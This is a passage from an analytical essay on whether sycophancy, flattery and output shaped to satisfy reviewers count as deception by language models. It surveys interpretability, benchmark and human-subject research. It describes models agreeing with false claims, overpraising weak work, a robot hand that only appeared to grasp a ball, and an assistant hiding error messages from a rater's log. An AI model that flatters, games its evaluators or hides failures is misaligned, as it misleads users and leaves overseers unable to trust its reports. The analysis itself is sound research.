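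On its own, however, the model almost never accepted a false claim in this dataset, because the problems were so easy. The researchers presumably set up the examples of false agreement. These examples show that a model can register a mistake, but not that it does so when it accepts a false claim on its own. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement is related to deception.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models detect a user's mistake even when they agree with it. In twelve open-weight models, Pandey studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Pandey ranked the heads by how differently they respond to true and false statements, and again by how differently they respond to users with right and wrong opinions. In the median model, 67% of the top heads appeared on both lists.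 When Pandey turned off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, its agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed (69% to 70%).

This is good evidence that an internal signal of error helps the model resist a mistaken user, but weaker evidence that the signal is present when the model doesn't resist. Gemma-2-2B resisted in 72% of cases, and Pandey's rankings use averages over all the prompts, so most of the signal could come from conversations in which the model corrected the user. The paper's title is also too strong, because Pandey uses "lying" for a signal that distinguishes true assertions from false ones and makes no claim about knowledge or intent.

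Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied only questions that a model answers correctly by itself but wrongly once the user states an opinion. They copied the model's internal activity, one layer at a time, from a run without the opinion into a run with it, and checked which layers restored the right answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, before the model retrieved an answer at layer 17. The opinion biased that retrieval, and the attention heads that normally carry the correct answer carried the user's answer instead.

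On this account, the model retrieves the wrong answer, much as people do in the Moses illusion, rather than finding the right one and hiding it. Silencing a small set of attention heads that carry the user's opinion removed most of the sycophancy and left accuracy on neutral questions almost unchanged, so the model still has the knowledge.

When the user only asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer, several heads instead carried the model's original, correct answer, apparently to suppress it. This is closer to Pandey's account. The disbelief condition may therefore be easier to meet when a user expresses doubt than when he states an answer, as he does in the test case. Chen, Ying and colleagues studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently.

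### Taking the user's word for it

A user's opinion is also evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one a probability of 80%. The user then picks the wrong one. If users like him are right with probability $r$, Bayes' rule says that the odds on the right answer should become

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{1-r}{r}.$$

If the user is right 60% of the time, the model should lower its estimate from 80% to about 73%. If he is right 90% of the time, the model should lower its estimate to about 31% and agree with him. It should switch to his answer only if $r$ is above 80%, which is a lot to assume about someone who says he isn't sure. So it is rational for a model to move somewhat towards a user's opinion, but models may move too far.

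In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) try to measure sycophancy by asking models for probabilities on uncertain questions, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. They asked each question with no opinion offered, with a named third party's opinion, and with the user's opinion. They count as sycophancy the extra shift in a model's answer when the opinion is the user's rather than the third party's.

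All the reported models shifted their estimates further toward an opinion when the user held it than when a third party did, but the size of the difference varied widely. If you convert the average shifts to an estimate that starts at 50%, GPT-4o mini moved to 58% for the third party and 60% for the user, so about 8 of those 10 points would have happened whoever held the opinion. Llama 3.2 3B moved slightly away from the third party's opinion, to 48%, but toward the user's, to 63%.

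Even the extra shift may be rational, since a user may know more about his own question than a stranger called Emma. Atwell and colleagues therefore also compared each model's estimates with what Bayes' rule implied from its other stated probabilities. The user's opinion usually made a model's error larger if the model had already overreacted to the evidence, and smaller, though only by luck, if it had underreacted. Their benchmark doesn't count the opinion itself as evidence, so it may overstate how often deferring to a user is a mistake. They use "beliefs" to mean the probabilities a model states, and assume nothing about its inner states.

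Shapira, Cheng and Orgad suggest that factual sycophancy is mostly a failure in how models ordinarily update their answers based on what they read. They took questions that four recent models answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. The models followed that sentence more often when it came from a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often if the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually sided with the source, whereas a model trying to flatter the user would presumably have sided with the user.

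They then told the models in some prompts that the user would see the answer and might reply, and in others that only a private grader would see it. The models deferred to the user about equally in both cases, although a separate points game confirmed that they could use information about who was watching. They deferred even though every prompt also stated that only factual correctness would affect the score, which meant that pleasing the user would not raise it.

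There is also some evidence from inside the models that sycophancy and deference to reliable sources rely on related but not identical mechanisms. In each of two smaller models, the researchers found 1,000 weights, about one in ten million, that supported sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic but also less willing to accept corrections from experts and textbooks. When the researchers repeated the search using claims from reliable sources instead of user opinions, about a third of the weights they found were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original search with fresh examples.

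Under an intentional definition, if the model has come to treat the user's claim about the capital of Australia as true, it can't deceive him by repeating it, because it doesn't disbelieve what it says. It is mistaken, like Mary with the wrong date on her phone. It can still be a bad source of advice. A doctor who believed whatever her last patient told her would be dangerous, but she wouldn't be deceiving anyone when she repeated it.

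The updating hypothesis doesn't establish what the model believes, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad acknowledge. A junior clerk might repeat whatever the most senior person in the room says without believing it, and his answers would also vary with the credibility of the source. The hypothesis also doesn't fully explain why the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a friend the user mentioned, a finding that agrees with the results in *BASIL*. Part of that gap could come from training on approval.

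### What is false about a political opinion?

The updating hypothesis fits the political case less well, because the user hasn't made any claim about taxes for the model to accept, and her age and home town are hardly evidence about whether the government should raise taxes.

It is also hard to say which of the user's beliefs would be false. Because agreeing with a contested or value-based claim isn't automatically an error, Bhattacharjee and colleagues label such claims separately from invalid ones. If the model tells a user that taxes on the rich should go up, and she already thought so, you can't show that she is now mistaken about taxes without settling the political question.

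She may still be mistaken about the model if she thinks that it considered the arguments and agreed with her, or that it would say the same to anyone. Both beliefs are false if a different biography would have produced the opposite answer. This is the same false belief as the second opinion about Sydney, but here it is the only one that an observer can identify without taking sides. It may also be enough to make her more confident in her opinion, since people reasonably become more confident when someone who seems impartial agrees with them. However, the evidence that people see sycophantic models as less biased comes from personal conflicts, and someone who has described herself to a chatbot before asking about taxes might well suspect that the answer was tailored to her.

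For the model to disbelieve this claim, it would need some representation of what it would tell other people. None of the experiments on opinion matching looked for one. Pandey tested agreement on contested claims with no factual answer and found that many of the same heads were active, but their output was almost unrelated to the signal for factual error. So there is no sign that a model treats the political opinion it voices as false. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared factual and opinion sycophancy directly and found that their representations were more unified in Gemma-3-12B and more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B, so findings about factual mistakes may not carry over to politics.

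A model may also agree with a user without working out what that user wants to hear. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points on average across 14 models. But agreement also rose when they gave the model a past conversation with somebody else. That conversation shouldn't have helped the model work out what this user wanted to hear, so personal talk of any kind seems to make models more agreeable.

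### Why some researchers call it deception anyway

Park and colleagues list sycophancy as one of four kinds of deception in general-purpose AI systems, alongside strategic deception, imitation and unfaithful reasoning. Their main reason is that chatbots agree with people systematically, whether or not those people are right, so the resulting false beliefs aren't coincidences. They also group the four kinds together because they think these pose connected risks and call for similar remedies, such as "lie detectors" that compare a system's output with what it represents as true.

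They admit that strategic deception is the standard case and that the other kinds are more complicated. They write that some people may deny that a sycophantic system is deceptive, because it may not "know" that it is systematically producing false beliefs. They also agree that only some of their cases are best explained by a system representing what the user believes. They reply that deception is a varied phenomenon and that its risks are pressing whether or not philosophers agree. That is a fair reason to study sycophancy and deception together, but it doesn't show that the two are the same. The updating hypothesis also weakens the practical argument, since a lie detector will find nothing if the model has accepted what the user told it.

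Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that a sycophant has always been someone who acts for a purpose, and that language models have no purposes. They say a model agrees because its training data, rewards and design favour agreement, so they prefer to call it complacent, meaning that it lets the user's claims go unchallenged. They would apply the word "sycophant", if at all, to a developer who keeps the model agreeable so that customers come back.

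Their explanation of how a model could learn to agree without wanting anything is plausible, and it resembles what Smith and colleagues call conditioned deception. But they mostly assert that models have no aims, which is a point in dispute. "Complacent" also describes the factual error better than the political view, because a model that infers a stranger's likely opinion from her home town and voices it before she does is doing more than failing to object.

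### The verdicts

Some definitions give a verdict on the evidence so far. Others depend on unsettled facts about the model's beliefs or its training.

| Definition | The factual error | The political view |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Unproven; not deception if the model has accepted the claim | Unproven |
| Carson | Unproven, but a model with no opinion could qualify | Unproven, with the same proviso |
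| Apollo Research; Smith and colleagues | Unproven | Unproven |
| Thormann | Unproven; not deception if the model has accepted the claim | Unproven |
| Kenton and colleagues | Deception where approval of the answer serves the training objective | Deception if she also takes the answer as impartial |
| Park and colleagues | Deception | Deception, if users believe the opinion is impartial |
| Chen, Fang and colleagues | Deception only if the model disagrees with the user | Doubtful |
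| Dung | Deception if the user's false belief helps win approval | The same |
| Artiga and Paternotte | Depends on why raters approved | Depends on why raters approved |
| Tarsney | Deception | Deception about the model's impartiality; about taxes, it varies |
| Causal, within a conversation | Probably not, for the models tested | Untested |
| Causal, across training | Open | Open, with some evidence against |

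Even if Pandey is right that the model registers the user's mistake, all the intentional definitions count its agreement as deception only if it also intends him to stay mistaken, or at least attempts to mislead him for some further end. The audience experiment comes closest to testing this, and it doesn't support the idea that models agree in order to please the person reading. Thormann's g-desires don't remove the difficulty, because they still require the model to be steered towards the user's false belief.

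Among the functional definitions, Tarsney's gives the clearest result. The user was unsure of their belief about Sydney and would give it up after looking at the evidence, but the answer made them more confident in it, so the answer is deceptive whatever the model believes. Political opinions are harder to classify. Suppose one user is 70% confident that taxes should be higher, another is 30% confident, and both would settle at 50% after reading everything relevant. A model that moves them to 80% and 20% has deceived both, by telling them opposite things. But if long reflection would have taken them to 90% and 10%, the model has deceived neither of them about taxes.

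Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether agreement is rewarded, and the evidence on that is mixed. When Sharma and colleagues sampled many answers and kept the one that Claude 2's preference model scored highest, agreement with users' wrong answers became less common. Other reward models favour agreement on a sizeable minority of factual prompts. Agreement may be rewarded more when the opinion is political or moral. On contested moral and interpersonal claims, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters on Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer by 19.6 points, compared with 3.3 points for the annotators of Community Alignment.

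Under Artiga and Paternotte's definition, whether agreement is deceptive also depends on why raters reward it. A rater who already shares the user's mistake may reward agreement because it matches her own view, and then the behaviour's function isn't to mislead her. An independent rater who had no view until a well-written falsehood convinced her is rewarding the model for misleading her. Replacing users with independent raters might therefore make agreement rarer but the remaining cases more clearly deceptive. Dung's definition has a similar complication, because the model didn't cause the original mistake that makes agreement attractive. For the agreement to be deceptive, the model has to gain from keeping the user mistaken or from his new belief that an independent source has confirmed his answer.

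Chen, Fang and colleagues compare the user's belief with the model's, so their approach, like the traditional definition, depends on what the model believes. In the political case, the model may have no belief about taxes to compare with the user's.

The causal definition gives a different result here than in the rater game. In that game, the model matched the rater's view regardless of the truth, so it counted as not believing that view. The models that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested often switched to a credible source's answer when it contradicted the user. By the behavioural test, this suggests that they believe the user's claim when nothing in the prompt contradicts it. If so, they do not meet the third of Sahbane and colleagues' conditions, which is that the model does not believe the claim. The audience experiment suggests that they do not meet the first condition either, which is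 that the model intends to win the user's approval.

When the causal definition is applied across training, the evidence is only indirect. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, and Perez and colleagues found that more reinforcement learning didn't increase opinion matching. A model retrained with guaranteed approval might therefore still agree with the user about Sydney and the other user about taxes.

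## Is it deception when a model flatters?

A model that calls a poor essay strong may leave the student falsely believing that the essay is good and that the model assessed it and thought well of it. She can hold either belief without the other. A student who thinks chatbots have poor taste may accept that the model liked her essay without concluding that it is good. Another may treat the compliment as a formality but still think, for her own reasons, that her essay is good.

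Honest readers differ about quality, but they also partly agree. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, asked two American schoolteachers with more than 30 years of classroom experience to pick out replies that praised the user too much. The teachers' agreement was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The user's belief about what the model thinks of the essay is easier to assess in one respect, because it is false if the model has no view, however good the essay is.

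### How much models overpraise

Vennemeyer and colleagues call praise excessive if it exceeds what the user's contribution deserves, given what you would expect from someone of that ability. A child who adds 5 and 5 deserves more praise than a mathematics professor who does so. By this measure, praise was excessive in 12% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15% from GPT-5.4, 29% from Qwen3 30B and 32% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

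The rate of overpraise depends heavily on the subject. Claude overpraised in 0.3% of replies about chemistry questions and 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning, where the user's contribution is a written argument and so most resembles an essay. In one case, an invented therapist gave a shallow answer to a moral question, and Claude told her that "most people would not arrive at" it naturally. Asking for an opinion, as the student does, also increased overpraise. Adding "What do you think?" to otherwise identical messages raised GPT-5.4's rate from 7.1% to 15.2%.

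Excessive praise isn't always misleading. An engineer who hears "Great work!" after solving a simple sum correctly hasn't learned anything false about the sum. Whether praise is deceptive depends more on how closely it follows quality. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted conversations by how much praise they warranted, on a scale fitted to their own judgements. Warranted praise increased about 200-fold from the bottom tenth to the top tenth, but GPT-5.4's actual praise increased only about fourfold. Its praise therefore carries some information, but much less than a trusting reader would assume.

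### If you expect to be flattered

Suppose half of all essays are good, and a student has no idea which half hers is in, so she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is good. If she knows that a model praises every essay, she learns nothing from its praise, and her estimate stays at 50%.

Now suppose the model praises all the good essays and 60% of the bad ones. Out of 100 essays, it praises 50 good ones and 30 bad ones, so 50/80 = 62.5% of praised essays are good. If the student's essay is bad and the model praises it, her estimate of the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 62.5%. The praise has misled her, even though she knew how often the model flatters.

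The model that flatters everyone therefore doesn't mislead an informed reader, while the more selective one can. But the selective model is also more useful, because the 40% of students with bad essays who get no praise can work out that their essays are bad. Across all students with bad essays, the average estimate of the chance that their essay is good falls from 50% to 37.5%, which is closer to the truth. A single compliment can therefore mislead even if the model's feedback as a whole leaves people better informed.

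Both models mislead students who take praise at face value. Out of 100 such students, 50 wrongly conclude that their essays are good if the model praises everything, and 30 do if it praises only some of the bad essays. Students don't have to be vain to make this mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* points out that even someone who reasons perfectly will reach wrong conclusions if she assumes that a biased source is unbiased.

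Real students don't know how often a model flatters people and have to guess. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a similar problem. A perfectly rational user is unsure about some yes-or-no fact and talks to a chatbot about it for 100 rounds. In a certain proportion of its replies, the chatbot gives whatever evidence best supports the opinion she has just voiced, true or not. Otherwise it reports a randomly chosen piece of true evidence. She knows that it may be sycophantic but not how often.

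This user was significantly more likely to become 99% sure of something false when 10–50% of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic than when it was impartial. Above 50%, the risk fell because she noticed the pattern and stopped relying on its replies. This matches the essay example, in which flattery misleads an informed reader only if it is mixed with honest feedback. Being informed still helped a lot, since users who assumed the chatbot was impartial became sure of something false far more often.

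Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that could select facts but not invent them. It misled informed users more than the chatbot that could invent facts, probably because selection is harder to detect. A model could similarly mislead a student by mentioning only the real strengths of her essay.

Students may also be less suspicious of a chatbot than of a person. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) notes that communication researchers have long studied flattery between people as a strategy. But Vennemeyer and colleagues cite research finding that users generally didn't think an AI had strategic motives for praising them.

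Some people may not want to discount the praise. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) draws on Simone Natale's idea of "banal deception", in which users take an active part in their own deception. A student who suspects that a compliment is empty and asks for another might be doing this. If she ends up believing the praise, the flattery would still count as deception under several functional definitions, although the model isn't solely responsible.

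### What affirmation does to people

People seem to make some allowance for flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it and was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks.

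After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, people with opposite leanings made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who had no chat. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected the chats to drive people further apart. When the experimenters told the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but it still didn't drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users adjust for the amount of flattery they are used to and react only to any extra. People who used AI less than weekly converged less, which fits this explanation.

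People may find it harder to discount approval of their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

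They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In the first, people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the second, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. People who got endorsement rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones, and were less willing to make amends, by 28% and 10%. In both experiments, they rated the endorsing replies about 9% higher in quality.

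The journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. The researchers told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its replies swayed them about as much as those they thought came from a person.

People's beliefs about the adviser did seem to matter. In the same experiment, endorsement had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, and many participants described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". So a student's belief that the model assessed her essay impartially may help convince her that the essay is good. This evidence is only correlational, because Cheng and colleagues measured how objective people found the adviser but didn't vary it.

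Their experiments also compare endorsement with disapproval. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this comparison doesn't show how people would have judged themselves without any AI, and some of the gap may exist because disapproving replies made people less sure of themselves. Neither team tested praise for a piece of work. The student's case resembles Cheng and colleagues' experiments more closely, because she cares how the verdict reflects on her, but it is still a guess that praise would affect her the same way.

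### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Training on user approval can make a model more flattering, and OpenAI has described how this probably happened to GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

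OpenAI's standard tests of the combined update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users over the testers.

OpenAI began releasing the new version of its model on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides complimenting people, the model had been validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI has since said that it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

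User approval counted in favour of this behaviour twice, first in training and then in the decision to release the update. That approval didn't show whether users believed what the model told them. A user gives the same thumbs-up whether he now thinks his business plan is brilliant or just enjoys the compliment. Under Artiga and Paternotte's definition, his click helps to make the flattery deceptive only if he gave it because he believed the praise.

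Some evidence suggests that people like the second man are common. In *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, Eisikovits and Turner report that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and removed the older model, many subscribers who had become attached to the old model's warm, agreeable tone complained until the company restored access. Vennemeyer and colleagues also cite studies in which praise from computers affected people's feelings and judgements even when they recognised it as insincere.

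But flattery might also benefit a company by making people less likely to check its AI's answers. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a company that wants its AI to look reliable and whose users are more likely to check answers that surprise them. Users are less likely to check answers close to what they already think, and if the company advertises high enough precision, this alone makes the AI sycophantic. A student who hopes that her essay is good is more likely to take it to a teacher if the AI calls it weak than if the AI calls it strong. This flattery works by keeping her confident in the AI, so her false belief is part of the reason the AI flatters her. Removing rewards for agreement from training wouldn't remove this incentive.

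### Does the model think the essay is weak?

A model that agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia may have given the user's opinion too much weight as evidence. This explanation is weaker for flattery, because a student who says she worked hard on an essay gives little evidence of its quality. Yet Sharma and colleagues found that assistants gave more positive feedback on the same text when users said they had written it or liked it.

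That doesn't prove that the model privately thinks less of the essay. People are more polite about writing when its author is in the room, and a model could have learned from its training data to do the same without judging the essay first.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues found some evidence that models represent praise separately from agreement. In Qwen3-30B, they could identify praise from the model's internal activity by layer 8, and the direction associated with praise was almost unrelated to the directions for agreement. Pushing the activity in the praise direction made the model praise users more but agree with them about as often as before, and pushing it towards agreement had little effect on praise. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where changing activity along the praise direction altered the rate of praise by 39 percentage points on average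 and the rate of agreement by up to 8.

Developers could train a model to stop agreeing with mistakes and find that it still flatters people. Evidence about agreement also reveals little about what a model registers when it praises bad work. The researchers compared true agreement with false agreement, but they didn't compare deserved praise with undeserved praise. They only added compliments such as "You are fantastic" to answers. To find out whether a model registers that an essay is weak, you would have to compare its internal states when it praises good essays and when it praises bad ones.

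You might find no difference if the model believed its own compliments, as in Thormann's example of a model with the false g-belief that all its users' ideas are brilliant. G-beliefs, his term for belief-like states, usually have to be fairly accurate to be useful, but he allows for exceptions where one kind of error has worse consequences than the other. If users punish undeserved criticism much more than undeserved praise, a model could do well by overrating everything they write.

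Such a model could still judge other people's essays accurately, because its false g-belief is about the user's ideas. So you couldn't refute Thormann's suggestion just by showing that the model gives the same essay a lower mark when a stranger wrote it.

Thormann doesn't count this as strategic deception, but the model isn't making an ordinary mistake either. It is like an assistant in a shop that hires only people who adore every coat it sells. Each assistant is sincere, but customers hear only praise because praise sells coats. If anyone has deceived the customers, it is whoever does the hiring. Artiga and Paternotte's definition could also count the assistants' praise as deceptive, if the hiring policy persists because customers believe what they hear.

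### Flattery as bullshit

In his essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt treats bullshit as a different category from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, but someone who bullshits doesn't care whether what he says is true, only whether it serves his purpose. Larry, who makes up beautiful stories for pleasure, comes close to bullshitting.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the idea of bullshit to chatbots in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They distinguish "soft" bullshit, speech produced without concern for truth, from "hard" bullshit, where the speaker also tries to mislead people about his aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang and colleagues tried to measure indifference to truth with an index of how little a model's claims depend on what it appears to believe. Consistent liars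 score low on the index, as honest speakers do, because their claims also depend on their beliefs. The researchers found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more indifferent to truth.

"Soft bullshit" describes a lot of flattery well. The term covers a model that has no opinion of the essay, a case the traditional definition of deception excludes, and it doesn't require that the model aim to make the student believe something. It also fits the finding that praise depends only weakly on quality. But GPT-5.4 isn't completely indifferent to quality. It praises good work more than bad work, and human annotators found almost no excessive praise in its replies about chemistry and economics. The label fits its comments on moral arguments much better than its comments on calculations.

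The category also leaves out two possible flatterers. The first is a model that registers the essay's faults but hides them to win approval, which makes it closer to a liar. The second, Thormann's sincere flatterer, says what it g-believes. If it rated every idea equally highly, the index couldn't score it, because a correlation can't be calculated when the ratings don't vary.

Flattery can be both bullshit and deception. Whether speech is bullshit depends on the speaker's attitude to the truth, while whether it is deception under a functional definition also depends on its effect on the listener. Chandra and colleagues' simulated chatbot is an example of both. It chooses whatever supports the user's latest opinion, without regard for truth or any long-term aim of convincing her of something, yet it can leave her almost certain of a falsehood.

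Frankfurt thought that bullshit involves a particular kind of deception. The bullshitter may not be trying to deceive us about the facts, but he hides his lack of interest in them. When a model flatters a student about her essay, the corresponding deception would be to make her believe that it has assessed the essay and thinks well of it. The model would fit Frankfurt's full description only if it were trying to give that impression. Otherwise its praise is at most soft bullshit, which by design doesn't require intent, so it seems to me that this category can't show whether the model intends to deceive.

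### The verdict on the essay

| Definition | Praise for the weak essay |
|---|---|
| Traditional; Apollo Research; Smith and colleagues | Unproven |
| Carson | Unproven, but a model with no view of the essay could qualify |
| Thormann | Unproven; not deception if the model g-believes its praise |
| Kenton and colleagues | Deception if she rewards the praise because she takes it as a real assessment |
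| Park and colleagues | Deception of readers who believe the praise |
| Chen, Fang and colleagues | Deception only if the model rates the essay lower than she comes to |
| Dung | Deception if her false belief helps to win approval |
| Artiga and Paternotte | Depends on whether raters believed the praise they rewarded |
| Tarsney | Deception if the praise makes her overrate the essay more than before |
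| Causal, within a conversation | Untested |
| Causal, across training | Open; the GPT-4o update suggests that approval matters |

The intentional definitions are harder to apply to praise than to the factual error, where researchers at least had evidence that models can register a user's mistake. To classify the praise as deception under these definitions, researchers would need to show both that the model rates the essay lower than it claims and that it is trying to change what the student believes.

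Tarsney's definition clearly classified the factual error, but whether it counts flattery as deception depends on the reader. A student who knows that the model praises everything keeps her old estimate of her essay, so the praise doesn't deceive her about it. A student who trusts the praise is deceived, because she ends up further from what she would think after studying the essay carefully. The same is true of a student who knows that the model is usually more selective with its praise, if it praises her bad essay.

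The GPT-4o update gives some support to the causal definition as applied to training, because the model became more flattering after OpenAI added users' clicks to the reward. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much the clicks contributed. Even an experiment that isolated their effect would show only that training had shaped the model to win approval, not that the approval depended on false beliefs.

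## Is it deception when output is shaped to look right to the person checking it?

A student may click thumbs-up on praise because it is pleasant to read, even if she doesn't believe it. But when someone checks only the first few pages of a spreadsheet and approves it, not knowing that page 40 is a mess, she does so because the pages she saw made her think the rest was clean too. The model's reward then depends on her false belief.

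### The robot hand

The best-known early example involves no language. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better attempt, and the system learned to produce the movements they chose. The hand ended up hovering between the ball and the camera, where it only appeared to be holding the ball.

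OpenAI wrote that such systems "trick the evaluators", which isn't literally true under the intentional definitions. The hand may have had states that tracked the ball's position, and these might even count as g-beliefs in Thormann's sense. But to deceive the evaluators, it would also need states about what they believed. It presumably had none, since it only ever received a score from them.

Most functional definitions count the hovering as deception. The evaluators saw a hand in front of a ball and chose that clip, which would have been the right choice if the hand had grasped the ball. It hadn't, and their choice raised its score. Hovering persisted through training because people mistook it for grasping, so it also meets Artiga and Paternotte's definition and fits their later account of deception as mimicry. Two functional definitions fit less well. Tarsney's is about statements, so applying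 it would mean treating a video clip as a statement. Chen, Fang and colleagues compare the receiver's belief with the signaller's, and the hand probably had no belief about whether it was holding anything.

The causal definition gives different results for the finished hand and its training process. The finished hand would have kept hovering even if its approval had been guaranteed, because it had no way to detect that. But the training process did adapt when OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. The lines made hovering harder to mistake for grasping but gave the hand no new abilities, so the fact that they solved the problem is good evidence that the evaluators' mistake had kept the hand hovering.

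### Deceptive inflation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of training in which raters see only part of what happens. For each run $s$ of a task, let $G(s)$ be the true value of what happened, by the rater's own standards. Let $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ be the value she would expect, given what she saw. Her overestimation error is

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big).$$

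For a policy $\pi$, write $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ for the average overestimation error and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ for the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, which is how good the policy looks to her. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

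In other words, the rater overestimates it by more, and it looks better to her.

In one example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then stop or try to install a second program, an attempt that succeeds half the time. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can let the log record any error or add a command that suppresses error messages. The run is worth 11 if both installations succeed and 1 if the assistant stops after the driver. If the second installation fails, the run is worth −4 when the log shows the error and −5 when the assistant hides it.

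When the log shows only the driver, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. If she thinks these are equally likely, she values the run at (1 − 5)/2 = −2, which is higher than the value she gives a failure she can see.

| Policy | Success | Failure: true value | Failure: as it looks | Average: true value | Average: as it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log errors | 11 | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
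| Hide errors | 11 | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors is worse than logging them but looks better to the rater. She overestimates a hidden failure by 3, or 1.5 on average across all runs, and never overestimates the policy that logs errors. Both conditions hold, so hiding errors is deceptive inflation relative to logging them. A more suspicious rater, who put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, would prevent this because a silent log would look worse to her than a logged error. When Lang and colleagues trained systems on the choices of simulated raters, the behaviour switched at the point their formula predicted.

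They also prove that if a policy looks best to the rater but isn't, it must show deceptive inflation, "overjustification" or both when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to her. (The proof assumes that what happens fully determines what she sees.) Overjustification means performing worse in order to stop the rater from underestimating you. Their example is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work he has done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. The theorem holds because the gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. If a policy looks better but is worse, that gap is larger, so the rater must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

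Overjustification is also tailored to the rater, but it leaves her better informed. A model that wastes half its time writing a detailed record of every cell it corrected annoys her but doesn't mislead her.

The definition of deceptive inflation compares two policies and sets no conditions on their internal representations or goals. Lang and colleagues base the idea on Park and colleagues' functional definition, and describe research on causal games as a separate line of work that adds intention as a requirement.

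Whether a model counts as deceptive depends heavily on the reference policy it is compared with. Suppose one model gets 60% of a spreadsheet right on every page, and another gets 95% right on the first pages and 90% on the rest. A rater who reads only the first pages slightly overestimates the second model and prefers it. The second model therefore shows deceptive inflation relative to the first, even though it is more accurate on every page. Lang and colleagues avoid this result by using the best possible policy as their reference. Even then, an honest mistake can count as deceptive inflation if it pleases the rater more than the truth would have.

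### Answers that convince people

In 2024 there was little evidence that ordinary training on human feedback would make a model better at misleading real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Another wrote computer programs.

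For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained to imitate people's judgements of such arguments and the other trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They didn't have enough human judgements of programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, people had checked programs similarly, with an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

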